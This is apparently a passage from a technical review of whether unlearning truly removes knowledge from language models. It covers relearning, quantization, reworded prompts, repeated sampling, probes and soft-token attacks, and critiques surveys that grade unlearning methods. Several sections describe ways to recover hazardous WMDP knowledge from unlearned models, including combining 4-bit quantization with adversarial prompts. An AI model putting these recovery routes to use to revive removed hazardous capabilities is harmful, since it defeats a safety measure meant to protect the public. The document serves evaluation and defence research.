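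Further training also failed when the unlearning was destructive enough. With 100 requests and a learning rate five times higher, gradient ascent again drove accuracy to zero, and relearning restored only 2.1%. Accuracy on retained text reached only 1.8%, so the method had destroyed the model. Before any further training, benchmark accuracy was zero both in these runs and in the ones that later recovered, but the average shift in the model's internal states was far larger in the runs that never recovered.

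Gradient ascent combined with WAGLE, which changes only the weights with the most influence on the forget set, came closest to resisting recovery. It reduced Yi-6B's forget accuracy to 37.8%, and training on retained text raised it to only 46.9%, recovering 22% of the lost accuracy. In a second run, forget accuracy fell to 27.8% and training on unrelated text raised it to 31.5%, recovering 7%. But the model also lost 10 to 14 points on retained text, and neither run retrained it on the forget set, a tenth of which had been enough for recovery in the main experiments. Xu, Yue and colleagues reasonably call this forgetting only "seemingly" irreversible.

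### Learning rate, training text and length

A relearning test can fail to recover knowledge because of how the test is set up. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues varied the test's settings one at a time on one task, in which Llama-3.2-1B had unlearned 10% of the TOFU authors. They measured extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of an answer that the model must be given before it completes the rest exactly, so higher values mean that more knowledge has been recovered.

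One pass through all the TOFU text at the lowest learning rate tested raised the RMU model's score only from 0.035 to 0.047. The score reached 0.461 at twice that rate and 0.611 at four times, but only 0.134 at 20 times, because the training had damaged the model. An evaluator who tried only the lowest or the highest rate would have called RMU robust. The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, mattered about as much. Three of the five optimizer settings that Chen and colleagues tried were useless for testing any method.

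The effect of the training text was less regular. After one pass, the RMU model reached 0.461 when it trained on forgotten and retained authors together, but stayed below 0.04 when it trained on either group alone. Length may be part of the reason, since one pass covers only 400 questions for the forgotten authors and 4,000 for both groups. But length can't explain the low score after training on the retained authors, who account for 3,600 questions. A different RMU model in the same paper, with the same authors to forget, rose from 0.056 to 0.291 when it trained on retained text alone. So the same method can respond differently to the same kind of text in different training runs.

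Averaged over three TOFU tasks, training on retained text alone raised the scores of models unlearned with RMU from 0.105 to 0.412, and of those unlearned with gradient ascent from 0.086 to 0.284. The control models, which lacked the facts, stayed at about 0.06 after the same training. This is strong evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning, because neither the text nor the practice it gave was enough to raise the controls' scores. RMU did no better on real knowledge. It lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 44.6% to 27.0%, but training on retained text raised the score to 42.4%, recovering 87.5% of the loss. The same training slightly lowered the original model's score, so it doesn't seem to have taught cybersecurity.

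It is still unclear why some texts revive knowledge better than others. A shared topic is the obvious explanation, but Xu, Yue and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2026) for the suggestion that similar sentence structure may matter more. The two are hard to separate using TOFU, because its retained questions resemble the forgotten ones in both topic and structure.

In the name experiment by Hu and colleagues, lists of English women's names revived the forgotten pair of men's names in 20% of tests, against 9% for gibberish. Japanese text ending in "Anthony", which is half of the pair, also revived the pair in only 9% of tests, while English text with the same ending revived it in 100%. Form evidently mattered, but the experiment offers only a small hint about sentence structure, because a change of language alters much more than that. If Yang and colleagues are right, a test that uses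 only text on the forgotten topic could miss an easier way to recover it.

The length of the further training had the most consistent effect. Chen and colleagues trained three unlearned models and a control on data about all the fictitious authors in TOFU, including the forgotten ones, for up to ten passes. One of the models had been unlearned with their own method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), which zeroes the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. The table shows the extraction strength after each stage.

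| Passes through the text | Control | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the knowledge eventually returns after every unlearning method, and that the real question is how fast. However, they tested only three methods on one small model. The last row also overstates how much knowledge survived unlearning, because by then the control had learned a good deal from the text too. The fifth pass is better evidence, because the control had barely changed by then, while the RMU model had recovered almost everything and the other two unlearned models had clearly pulled ahead of the control.

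### Defences buy time

If the trouble is that the old solution lies close by, one remedy is to make the model fail on the forget set throughout the surrounding region. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, do this with sharpness-aware minimization, an existing training technique. With the forget and retain losses defined earlier, the aim becomes

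$$\min_\theta \left[\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L_f(\theta+\epsilon) + \lambda L_r(\theta)\right]$$

At each step, the method searches for the small weight change $\epsilon$ that would revive the most forgotten material, then trains the model so that even this change revives little. In experiments on WMDP and MUSE, this consistently reduced how much relearning recovered and also made jailbreaks less effective. However, the training considers only changes up to size $\rho$, and a longer or more forceful relearning run can move the weights further than that. A larger $\rho$ would cover more attacks, but would probably make it harder to preserve performance on the retain set.

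*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests a defence against relearning. Unlearning with NPO lowers Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to 26%. Three passes of relearning raise this to 51% without the defence, but the defended model stays at 26%. With 60 training samples, the undefended model reaches 63% and the defended one reaches 36%. If the original score was the 63.7% that Li and colleagues measured before unlearning, the two models recovered 98% and 27% of the lost accuracy. The samples came from the hazardous text itself, so some of this gain may be new learning, but the defence clearly slows recovery.

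Other defences change how the weights move during unlearning. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports that updates treating each weight matrix as a whole led to less recovery than ordinary updates for every unlearning objective tested. The relearning used only a tenth of the forget set. FRP, which chooses its weights more selectively, regained about a fifth to a half as much as RMU when Chen and colleagues compared versions with similar remaining ability. In the ten-pass experiment above, though, FRP started with a model utility of 0.405, against 0.568 for NPO and 0.581 for RMU, so some of its apparent robustness there came from weakening other abilities.

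Defences that train against simulated attacks tend to work best against the attacks used in training. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reports that TAR, a well-known example, is sensitive to learning rates not used in its training and loses some retained accuracy. It also cites a 2026 comparison in which no earlier method withstood ordinary fine-tuning once the learning rate varied, so resisting fine-tuning at a single learning rate is fairly weak evidence that a defence is robust.

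## Experiments that find knowledge without further training, from mid-2024

Several tests look for surviving knowledge without further training, by compressing the model, varying the question, reading the model's internal states or adding material to the prompt. Most take less effort than further training, and some of the same steps happen in ordinary use, with no attack intended. But a few of these tests can also get the right answer from a model that never knew it, so control models matter here too.

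### How rounding undoes a small change

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest point on a coarse grid. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give this formula for a group of weights $w$ stored with $N$ bits:

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

In their illustration, the largest weight is 200 (real weights are far smaller), so the grid points are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.56 apart at 8 bits. Suppose a weight starts at 30 and unlearning moves it to 33. Both values round to 25 at 4 bits, which erases the change, but at 8 bits they round to 29.7 and 32.8 and remain distinct.

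Some weights do not return to their old value. A weight that moves from 37 to 38 passes the midpoint between two grid points, so its 4-bit value jumps from 25 to 50. If the weights are spread evenly between grid points, a change of 3 has this effect on about one weight in eight. Rounding therefore cancels most small changes and exaggerates a few, and only an experiment can measure how much knowledge returns.

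Unlearning tends to make small changes to a model's weights because developers want to keep its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues point out that MUSE used a peak learning rate of 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of Llama-3-8B. A retain loss also keeps the weights near their starting values. They hypothesize that the 4-bit versions of the original and unlearned models are therefore almost identical.

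### From 21% to 83%

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained models to unlearn the news articles and Harry Potter books from MUSE. They used gradient ascent (GA) and NPO, each alone and with each of two kinds of retain loss. One trains the model on the retain set, and the other keeps its output probabilities on that set close to the original model's ("output matching" in the table below). With a retain loss, the unlearned models kept on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits.

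The two percentages seem to have different baselines. For GA with output matching on the books, the share rises from 13% to 89%. The first figure is the unlearned model's word-for-word recall divided by the original model's (13.0/99.8), but the second fits only if the divisor is the original model's score at 4 bits (75.6/85.3). Using the 4-bit score is a reasonable way to allow for the general damage from quantization, but it makes the recovery look larger. Measured against the full-precision original, quantization restores 72% of the recall that unlearning removed.

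The table gives word-for-word recall of the books on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| GA alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| GA, retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| GA, output matching | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
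| NPO, output matching | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

The comparison with the retrained model makes this strong evidence. That model's recall score hardly changed at 4 bits, so rounding alone does not make a model recite Harry Potter. Three of the four unlearned models with a retain loss scored far higher than it did. The fourth, GA with retain training, barely passed it on recall, but its score for answering questions about the books rose from 2.9 to 33.7. On those questions, the retrained model scored 24.1 at 4 bits, and the original model scored 36.8.

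The news results are less informative, because at 4 bits even the original model recalled the articles poorly (34.2, against 18.5 for the retrained model). The small gap between these scores makes it hard to tell whether removed knowledge was recovered.

The model unlearned with GA alone recovered nothing, much like the ruined Yi-6B model in the relearning experiments. It had also lost all its measured knowledge of the retain set, so this doesn't count as successful unlearning. Models trained with a retain loss often improved on retained material when they were quantized to 4 bits. The score for GA with output matching rose from 33.7 to 51.3, about level with the 4-bit original. This supports the explanation that rounding restores the old weights, which should also undo the side effects of unlearning.

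Quantizing with either of two more sophisticated methods, which use sample text to choose the rounding, gave similar results on the news articles. RMU was also vulnerable, and quantization raised the model's recall of the books from 14.2 to 50.5. But before quantization that model had also lost its knowledge of the material it was meant to retain, and it regained much of that knowledge afterward, so some of the rise probably came from recovering general ability.

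Recovery was smaller on RWKU, a benchmark that tests whether models can forget famous people. GA had lowered the original model's score on plain questions from 76.4 to 27.6, and the score rose back to 49.3, a recovery of 44% of the loss. NPO recovered only 16%. The 83% figure is an average for certain methods on MUSE, so a survey that quotes it as a general rate overstates the evidence.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a defence based on their explanation. It uses a larger learning rate, so that rounding doesn't erase the changes to the weights, and updates only the parts of the model that matter most for the forget set. These larger changes make it harder to protect everything else. For NPO with retain training, the defence cut 4-bit recall of the books from 66.0 to 0.0, but knowledge of retained material also fell from 53.2 to 43.2. In another combination, a truthfulness score fell from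 35.1 to 0.2.

### Is 8-bit storage safe?

Zhang and colleagues found that 8-bit models behaved much like full-precision ones. Khan and Sohel (2026) go further in *DurableUn* and call 8-bit quantization universally harmless, but their own results don't support that.

They unlearned 10% of the TOFU authors from Llama-3-8B-Instruct by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. They then simulated quantization by rounding weights with their own formula. At a simulated 4 bits, the accuracy of the model unlearned with GA rose from 2.8% to 26.2% on forgotten questions and stayed at about 53% on retained questions.

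At a simulated 8 bits, forget accuracy was exactly zero for every method, including NPO, which had failed to unlearn in this set-up and scored 63.6% at full precision. Harmless rounding would have left NPO near that score, so the zero suggests that the simulated 8-bit test broke the models. Accuracy on retained questions would have revealed such damage, but the paper reports it only for 4 bits.

In an appendix, Khan and Sohel report a more realistic test, in which they merged the adapter into the model and quantized the merged model with standard software. The pattern reversed: GA's forget accuracy rose from 7.0% at full precision to 11.0% at 8 bits, but fell to 1.4% at 4 bits. They acknowledge the reversal and limit their claim about 4-bit recovery to unmerged adapters. The 8-bit rise is only four points and has no control, so it is weak evidence that 8-bit storage is dangerous. The 4-bit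 result matters more because it suggests that recovery depends on how developers unlearn and quantize the model.

Khan and Sohel also propose a method that trains the model so that its forgetting survives simulated rounding. At its strongest setting, accuracy on TOFU's forgotten questions stayed below 5% in all their quantization tests, but accuracy on retained questions was also below 5%, and a model that has lost nearly everything easily passes a recovery test. A weaker setting kept accuracy on retained questions at 31.7%, but the model still scored 27.5% on the forgotten ones at full precision.

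### Rewording the question

Prompt attacks need no access to a model's weights, so they matter even when a company keeps the weights private. In 2023, Patil and colleagues had already recovered edited facts by rewording questions. Later tests also suggest that prompts can recover removed knowledge, though the results are less uniform than those for quantization.

RWKU has plain and adversarial questions. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the original model scored about the same on both (76.4 and 77.7), so the two sets are roughly comparable. After GA, the model scored 27.6 on the plain questions but 51.2 on the adversarial ones. A model trained to say it didn't know the answer scored 25.7 on the plain questions and 34.2 on the adversarial ones. But NPO scored slightly lower on the adversarial questions than on the plain ones, so adversarial questions don't recover more knowledge after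 every unlearning method.

Combining recovery methods can also recover more knowledge than using each alone. Compressing the GA model to 4 bits raised its score on the adversarial questions to 68.6, nearly nine-tenths of the original model's full-precision score. Testing compression and prompting separately would have underestimated their combined effect.

The layout of a prompt may matter as well as its wording. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that the Harry Potter model tested by Lynch and colleagues revealed all the unlearned information when the prompts were reworded by hand in a chat format. This was exploratory work, and they give no recovery rate for it. They suspect that the unlearning was overfitted to one layout, in which two line breaks separate the prompt from the answer. If so, a developer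 could get a reassuring result by testing with the layout used in training.

### Asking 128 times

Most benchmarks record one answer per question, generated by picking the most probable token at every step. Deployed models usually sample tokens according to their probabilities instead, so the same question can get different answers. If a model has a 1% chance of giving the forgotten answer, a single sample will almost never contain it, but the chance that it appears at least once in 128 independent samples is $1-0.99^{128}$, or 72%.

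Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turn this into a measure. If $S_1,\ldots,S_k$ are the scores of $k$ sampled answers to one question, then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\right]$$

It is the expected score of the most revealing answer. To estimate it, they generate $n=200$ answers per question. When each answer either leaks or doesn't, and $c$ of the 200 leak, the estimate is

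$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which averages over every possible group of $k$ answers and so varies less than a single group would.

Their TOFU experiments used the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. An answer scored 1 if a separate language model classified it as implying the true answer, and 0 otherwise. The table gives results with unrestricted sampling. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, and LoUK and RULE are other recent methods.

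| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The rise in NPO's score from 0.206 to 0.745 is not strong evidence of recovered knowledge by itself, because the retrained model's score (second row) also rose, to 0.622, though that model had never seen these authors. With enough attempts, a model will guess some answers correctly, and a lenient judge may accept others. Reisizadeh and colleagues give an example. Asked which bus number would replace route 666 to the Polish town of Hel, a model retrained without the news article correctly answered 669 in one of 64 attempts, possibly by guessing a number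 close to 666.

The useful comparison is therefore with the retrained model. NPO's score was 31% of the way from the retrained model's score to the original model's with one sampled answer and 47% with 128, so repeated sampling does reveal some surviving knowledge that one answer misses. BLUR-NPO's score also rose with more answers, but it stayed below the retrained model's throughout, so the rise is not evidence of recovery. The paper's subtitle, *Unlearning Does Not Make LLMs Forget Under Probabilistic Decoding*, is stronger than these TOFU results support.

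Testing a single answer can also change which method looks better. LoUK leaked less than half as much as BLUR-NPO on the first answer but more after 128 answers. This is an exception, as Reisizadeh and colleagues report that rankings mostly stay the same as the number of answers grows.

Sampling settings also greatly affect how much a model leaks. A common setting called top-p restricts sampling to the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With the threshold at 0.2, leaks on TOFU barely increased with more attempts, even when other settings encouraged variety. A company could easily reduce leaks by fixing a low threshold, but this wouldn't remove any knowledge, and anyone who downloads the weights can change the setting.

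On WMDP, repeated sampling increased leaks from the model unlearned with RMU but not from the one unlearned with NPO. The NPO result is less impressive because that model produced gibberish when it had to write its own answers.

The proposed remedy, RULE, samples many answers during unlearning, adds the ones that leak to the forget set and trains again. Its TOFU scores are excellent if the aim is to stop the model from ever giving the answer. They are less close to the ideal of a retrained model, which would guess many of these answers in 128 attempts. A model that so consistently fails to give the correct answers may reveal what its developer removed, much as an abnormally low probability does on MUSE's privacy measure.

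### When a probe finds nothing

Reading a model's internal states can reveal knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers, as it did for the Harry Potter model. But knowledge may remain even when this method finds little. Li and colleagues' probes found almost nothing after unlearning, yet further training on ten unrelated examples later restored most of an RMU model's hazardous capabilities.

The reason may be that RMU pushes the states toward the same vector $c\,u$, whatever the hazardous text is about. If this worked perfectly, every such text would produce the same state at the chosen layer, and a probe there could not distinguish one text from another. But the later layers, which RMU leaves unchanged, could still hold the knowledge in their weights without receiving the input they need to retrieve it. Further training would then only have to restore that input.

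*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies a close relative of RMU that makes the difference between states and weights clearer. Its additive method trains the model toward $h + c\,v$, where $v$ is a fixed direction, instead of replacing the original state $h$. With a random $v$, the method cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP questions from 54.4% to 25.6%, about chance level, while the model's MMLU score fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%.

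Yet the target itself keeps all the information in the original state. A linear probe with weights $w$ tells two states apart by the difference in their scores, and adding the same vector to both leaves that difference unchanged:

$$w^\top(h_1+c\,v)-w^\top(h_2+c\,v)=w^\top(h_1-h_2)$$

Under RMU's target, both states become $c\,u$, so the difference between them is zero. If each method met its target exactly, a probe could therefore succeed on one model and fail on the other, even though both models did badly on the test. Real training only approximates these targets, so this argument doesn't predict how a particular probe will perform.

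When Dang and colleagues used a direction associated with truthful answers as $v$, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on one multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 39.0% to 44.9%, while its WMDP accuracy still fell to 28.2%. Very different directions can therefore disrupt hazardous answers about equally well. This fits the view that the method blocks access to the knowledge, though it doesn't prove that the knowledge is still there.

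### Supplying the missing knowledge

Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that a model can use forgotten knowledge once someone describes it in the prompt. Language models can learn new information from a prompt and reason with it, and unlearning is supposed to preserve this ability. For example, a model that has forgotten one of TOFU's invented authors could read a short biography of her and answer questions about her.

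It's doubtful whether this should count as recovery. A model retrained without the removed data could give the same answers when given the same biography, so the answers wouldn't show what survived in the weights. The same is true of answers that combine the biography with general knowledge, such as the author's age when her first book appeared. The evidence would be much better if the model named a book that the biography left out and that nobody could guess from it. Even then, the experimenter should give the same prompt to a control model.

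The early test in which Lynch and colleagues supplied a summary of the Harry Potter series is weak evidence by this standard, because answers scored higher for using vocabulary that the summary may have contained. Prompts with a few solved questions are more informative if those questions don't give away the tested answers. Chen and colleagues report that *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* recovered knowledge with five solved questions. These could still raise the score by showing the model how to answer, especially if unlearning had pushed its score below chance.

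The argument in *UnUnlearning* matters even if it describes ordinary learning. For a privacy request, a model does little harm by repeating details that the user has just typed in. For hazardous knowledge, even a perfectly retrained model could help a user who has some of the pieces combine them. Preventing that would take another safeguard, such as a filter on the model's answers.

### Attacks that can produce any answer

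A soft token is a vector that an experimenter feeds directly into the model in place of a word. It doesn't have to correspond to any word, so an optimizer can adjust it freely until the model produces a chosen text. Earlier experimenters had used soft tokens to extract supposedly unlearned information. Chen and colleagues asked whether soft tokens could also make a model produce information it had never learned.

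Researchers attacked versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and counted how many soft tokens it took to make them produce the TOFU answers. For Llama-2, the average was 3.07 for the model that had never trained on TOFU, 2.95 for the one that had, and between 3.06 and 3.40 for seven unlearned versions. None of the differences was statistically significant, though the counts varied so widely between prompts that the test could have missed a small one. Because the attack also worked on the model that had never trained on TOFU, its success on an unlearned model can't show that the model kept the knowledge.

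Chen and colleagues then tried strings of random characters, which almost certainly appear in no training data. A single soft token could make the model produce a string of 150 characters, and ten could make it produce more than 400. Some runs failed and had to be restarted, but no string needed more than ten restarts.

The information in these strings must have come from the attack. Each character was one of 94 possibilities, so 150 characters carry about 980 bits. A soft token for these models consists of 4,096 numbers, more than enough to encode that much. The optimizer had the target text and could in effect write it into the token. A successful attack on an unlearned model may likewise have written the forgotten answer into the token.

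This objection applies more to some recovery tests than to others. Quantization uses none of the forgotten text, and Zhang and colleagues' comparison with a retrained model confirms that rounding didn't create the recovered passages. Repeated sampling doesn't supply the answer either, but it gives the model many chances to guess and lets the experimenter pick out a correct guess. Soft tokens are an extreme case because the attacker optimizes a separate set for each answer. An experimenter could instead train one set on some of the forgotten questions and test it on others, as Deeb and Roger did with further training. The tokens could still teach the model a style of answering, but they couldn't contain the test answers.

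## Surveys that list and rate methods, 2025

By the start of 2025, experimenters had recovered supposedly removed knowledge by several routes, in some cases with clear figures and a control model. Survey writers therefore had substantial evidence to report, and had to decide what it meant for each unlearning method. One survey graded methods for "robust forgetting" and gave its top grade to gradient ascent, although several of those experiments had recovered knowledge that gradient ascent was supposed to have removed.

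### One survey in two versions

*A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Geng, Li and colleagues, March 2025) reviewed methods, benchmarks and tests. In May, they posted a revision, *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, with the first two authors in reverse order. The revision is the one that counted adversarial tests in earlier surveys. The two versions present their judgements of the methods differently.

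The March version divides the methods into ten groups and marks the problems that each group still has to solve, which can be keeping the model useful, forgetting well or running efficiently. Six groups have a mark for forgetting, and a paragraph next to the table gives the reasons:

- relabelling (training on replacement text, as with the Harry Potter model) and knowledge distillation (training the model to copy an altered teacher) suffer from relearning;
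- representation engineering, the group that includes RMU, is more susceptible to adversarial attacks;
- contrastive decoding (correcting the model's outputs with those of a helper model) and input/output methods such as filters don't truly remove the knowledge;
- task vectors, which subtract a set of weight changes from the model, locate the knowledge imprecisely.

Putting the evidence here is useful because someone choosing a method will see it beside that method. But gradient ascent, preference optimization (which includes NPO), reinforcement learning and locate-then-unlearn methods have no mark for forgetting. Locate-then-unlearn methods find the weights or neurons that matter most to the unwanted knowledge and change only those.

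Hu and colleagues had already recovered most of the lost score after gradient ascent and after NPO, and Geng and colleagues cite that work in their chapter on evaluation. The same chapter gives the survey's only recovery figure, the rise from 21% to 83% after 4-bit quantization, and correctly limits it to methods that try to preserve the model's usefulness. Those methods were gradient ascent and NPO with a retain loss, so the figure concerns two of the groups with no mark for forgetting.

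The reasons for the marks are also uneven. The source for relearning after relabelling and distillation, including relearning from unrelated text, is Lynch and colleagues, who tested a single relabelled model by training it further on sentences from the Harry Potter books. The striking result for unrelated text came from Łucki and colleagues, who got it with RMU. A reader of the March table would think that relearning affects only two groups of methods, but experimenters had also found it after gradient ascent, NPO and RMU.

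In the May version, Geng and colleagues grade groups of methods on how robustly they forget. They rate gradient ascent and locate-then-unlearn methods "high", representation engineering "medium" and input/output methods "low". They also write that gradient ascent "excels in robustly forgetting target data". They give no criterion or source for these grades, and they acknowledge that they ran no experiments.

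The grades may be based on the March marks. Neither group with a high grade had a mark for forgetting in March, while the groups graded medium and low each had one. If so, the lack of a listed problem was taken as a sign of strength. That would be a mistake even without the contrary evidence, because a method may have no mark only because nobody has attacked it.

### Better on the tests than on their results

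The March chapter on evaluation covers the existing tests much better. It begins its discussion of forgetting by distinguishing real forgetting from suppression, and it covers all five recovery routes in some form. It describes one attack that changes a model's internal states as well as reading them. The attacker runs the original and unlearned models on forget data, computes the average difference between their states at each layer, and removes the direction of that difference from the unlearned model's states while it answers. Geng and colleagues say extensive experiments confirmed that the attack works, but they give no recovery rate.

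Some of the descriptions are wrong or too strong. The chapter says that two jailbreak prompts successfully reached the Harry Potter model's memory, although Lynch and colleagues found only a modest rise in its score. A more serious mistake concerns the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. TOFU uses this test to compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, so a small difference is good. The March version describes comparing the model before and after unlearning, but still says that a smaller difference means more successful unlearning. By that rule, a method that left the model unchanged would get the best possible result.

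The evaluation chapter in the May version names the recovery routes but gives no figures, omitting even the earlier 21% and 83%. The May version's future directions don't mention recovery. The March list of future directions consisted of formal guarantees of effectiveness, unlearning in models that also handle images, and complex requests such as forgetting everything about a person. A formal guarantee could in principle rule out recovery, but Geng and colleagues present the issue as a lack of theory and don't mention the experiments in which methods had failed.

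### What "robust" could have meant

A charitable reading of the high grade is that "robust" meant thorough. The grade would then reflect that gradient ascent suppresses the forget set more completely than other methods do, even if later training or compression restored the knowledge.

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning trials for each. The comparison left out plain gradient ascent but included GradDiff, which adds training on the retain set. The forgetting score combines four measures of the knowledge left in the model, inverted so that a higher score means less knowledge. The privacy score uses four membership inference attacks, and the utility score reflects both general performance and the fluency of answers about the forgotten authors. The table shows the retrained model and four of the eight methods.

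| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the authors | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

GradDiff forgot far more than any other method, and the next best scored only 0.63. The "high" rating is therefore right as a description of suppression on this benchmark. But a model that had never seen the authors scored 0.31, and GradDiff's answers are nothing like that model's, which also explains its very poor privacy score. SimNPO, a version of NPO that adjusts for answer length and works without comparing the model with the original, came first overall mainly because it stopped forgetting at about the right point.

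GradDiff's last place depends on how Dorna and colleagues combine the scores. They use a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag close to zero:

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.97}+\frac{1}{0.003}+\frac{1}{0.79}} \approx 0.009$$

With an ordinary average, GradDiff would score 0.59 and move up to second place behind SimNPO (0.65). Dorna and colleagues warn that different ranking schemes can give very different results. A survey that grades methods therefore needs to state its criteria, even for results measured before any attempt to recover the knowledge.

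The charitable reading also does not easily explain the low grade for input/output methods. A filter that catches every question about a topic suppresses the answers completely, so the way these methods work is no reason to grade them low for thorough suppression. The reason given in March was that they leave the knowledge in the model. That is fair if the standard is removal, but gradient ascent had not met that standard either. The reason given for representation engineering was its weakness under attack. If the May grades rest on the same reasons, the column reflects a different standard for each of these groups and can't be used to compare them.

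### Recovery tests that grade the measures

*OpenUnlearning* also includes relearning and quantization tests, but they serve to judge the benchmark's measures of knowledge. Dorna and colleagues took about 400 unlearned versions of a small Llama model, produced with the eight methods, and left out those that had lost more than 20% of their utility. For each measure, they also left out the models that it didn't count as having unlearned. They then trained the remaining models on the forget set, gave a retrained control the same training, and computed

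$$R = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{change in the control's score}}{\text{change in the unlearned model's score}}\right)$$

A result of 1 means the unlearned model learned the material no faster than a control model that had never seen it. The result was 0.68 for extraction strength, 0.48 for a simple measure of word overlap and 0.43 for a version of the truth ratio. By these measures, the control gained roughly half as much as the unlearned models did from the same text. Another measure, the probability of a reworded correct answer, showed almost no difference, at 0.98. The results are good evidence that some of the knowledge had survived, because they come from many models that were still usable and include a control.

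Quantization to 4 bits had less effect. On a similar scale, where 1 means that quantization did not raise the measured knowledge, extraction strength scored 0.95 and word overlap 0.93, but the raw probability of the answer scored only 0.60. Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on MUSE.

The results cover all the methods together, so they don't show whether gradient ascent deserved a higher grade than RMU. The ranking in the table above describes the models before any attempt to recover the removed knowledge.

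### How the order changes under attack

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* comes closer to a direct test of the grades. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, used twelve methods to remove the WMDP biology material from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They put the methods into three families:

- relatives of gradient ascent, which push the model's outputs away from the original's (GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and two hardened versions of NPO);
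- relatives of RMU, which disturb the internal states;
- methods that teach the model to refuse or to answer as if it knew little.

Before any attack, methods related to RMU had the best overall balance between forgetting and keeping other abilities. Refusal methods came second, and methods related to gradient ascent came last.

The attacks changed that order. In one, Fan and colleagues trained each unlearned model on the forgotten text for 100 steps, with four samples per step. In another, they trained it on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics and judging the tone of film reviews, for 250 steps with 32 samples per step. Both brought back some of the hazardous answers. Training on the forgotten text brought back more, with only 400 samples compared with 8,000 for the unrelated tasks.

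Among methods without special hardening, those related to gradient ascent generally held up best against training on the forgotten text. With unrelated text, the order could reverse, and RMU held up better than NPO on multiple-choice questions. The experiment had no control model, so some of the gains from training on the forgotten text may be new learning rather than recovered knowledge. New learning is a much less likely explanation for the gains from training on the mathematics and the film reviews. Most scores appear only in charts, which show the order of the method families more clearly than the size of the differences.

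Methods related to gradient ascent also resisted jailbreaks better than those related to RMU, but Fan and colleagues suggest this may be because models trained with them can barely write about the topic at all. Asked about a risk of obtaining virus particles, the NPO model kept repeating "@nate". Its scores for the four answer letters were all close to zero, and its most probable tokens were meaningless. The RMU model also produced nonsense on that question but kept more of its general ability, scoring 60% on MMLU against the NPO model's 46%.

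The same damage could explain part of their resistance to relearning, since a badly broken model needs more repair before it can answer anything. In the experiments by Xu, Yue and colleagues, the gradient-ascent runs that never recovered were the ones that had destroyed the model. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* doesn't test this explanation directly. It reports that hardening with sharpness-aware minimization improved resistance to relearning and jailbreaks, so damage probably doesn't explain all of the resistance.

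Quantization shows how much a ranking depends on the benchmark. The table gives scores out of 100 for NPO and RMU. The scores for the Harry Potter books from MUSE measure answers to questions, and those for WMDP are accuracy on the hazardous questions and on MMLU.

| Method and test | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| NPO, forgotten books | 2.1 | 30.3 |
| NPO, retained material | 55.3 | 48.8 |
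| RMU, forgotten books | 24.4 | 8.2 |
| RMU, retained material | 59.6 | 25.8 |
| NPO, WMDP | 28 | 28 |
| NPO, MMLU | 46 | 46 |
| RMU, WMDP | 27 | 26 |
| RMU, MMLU | 60 | 56 |

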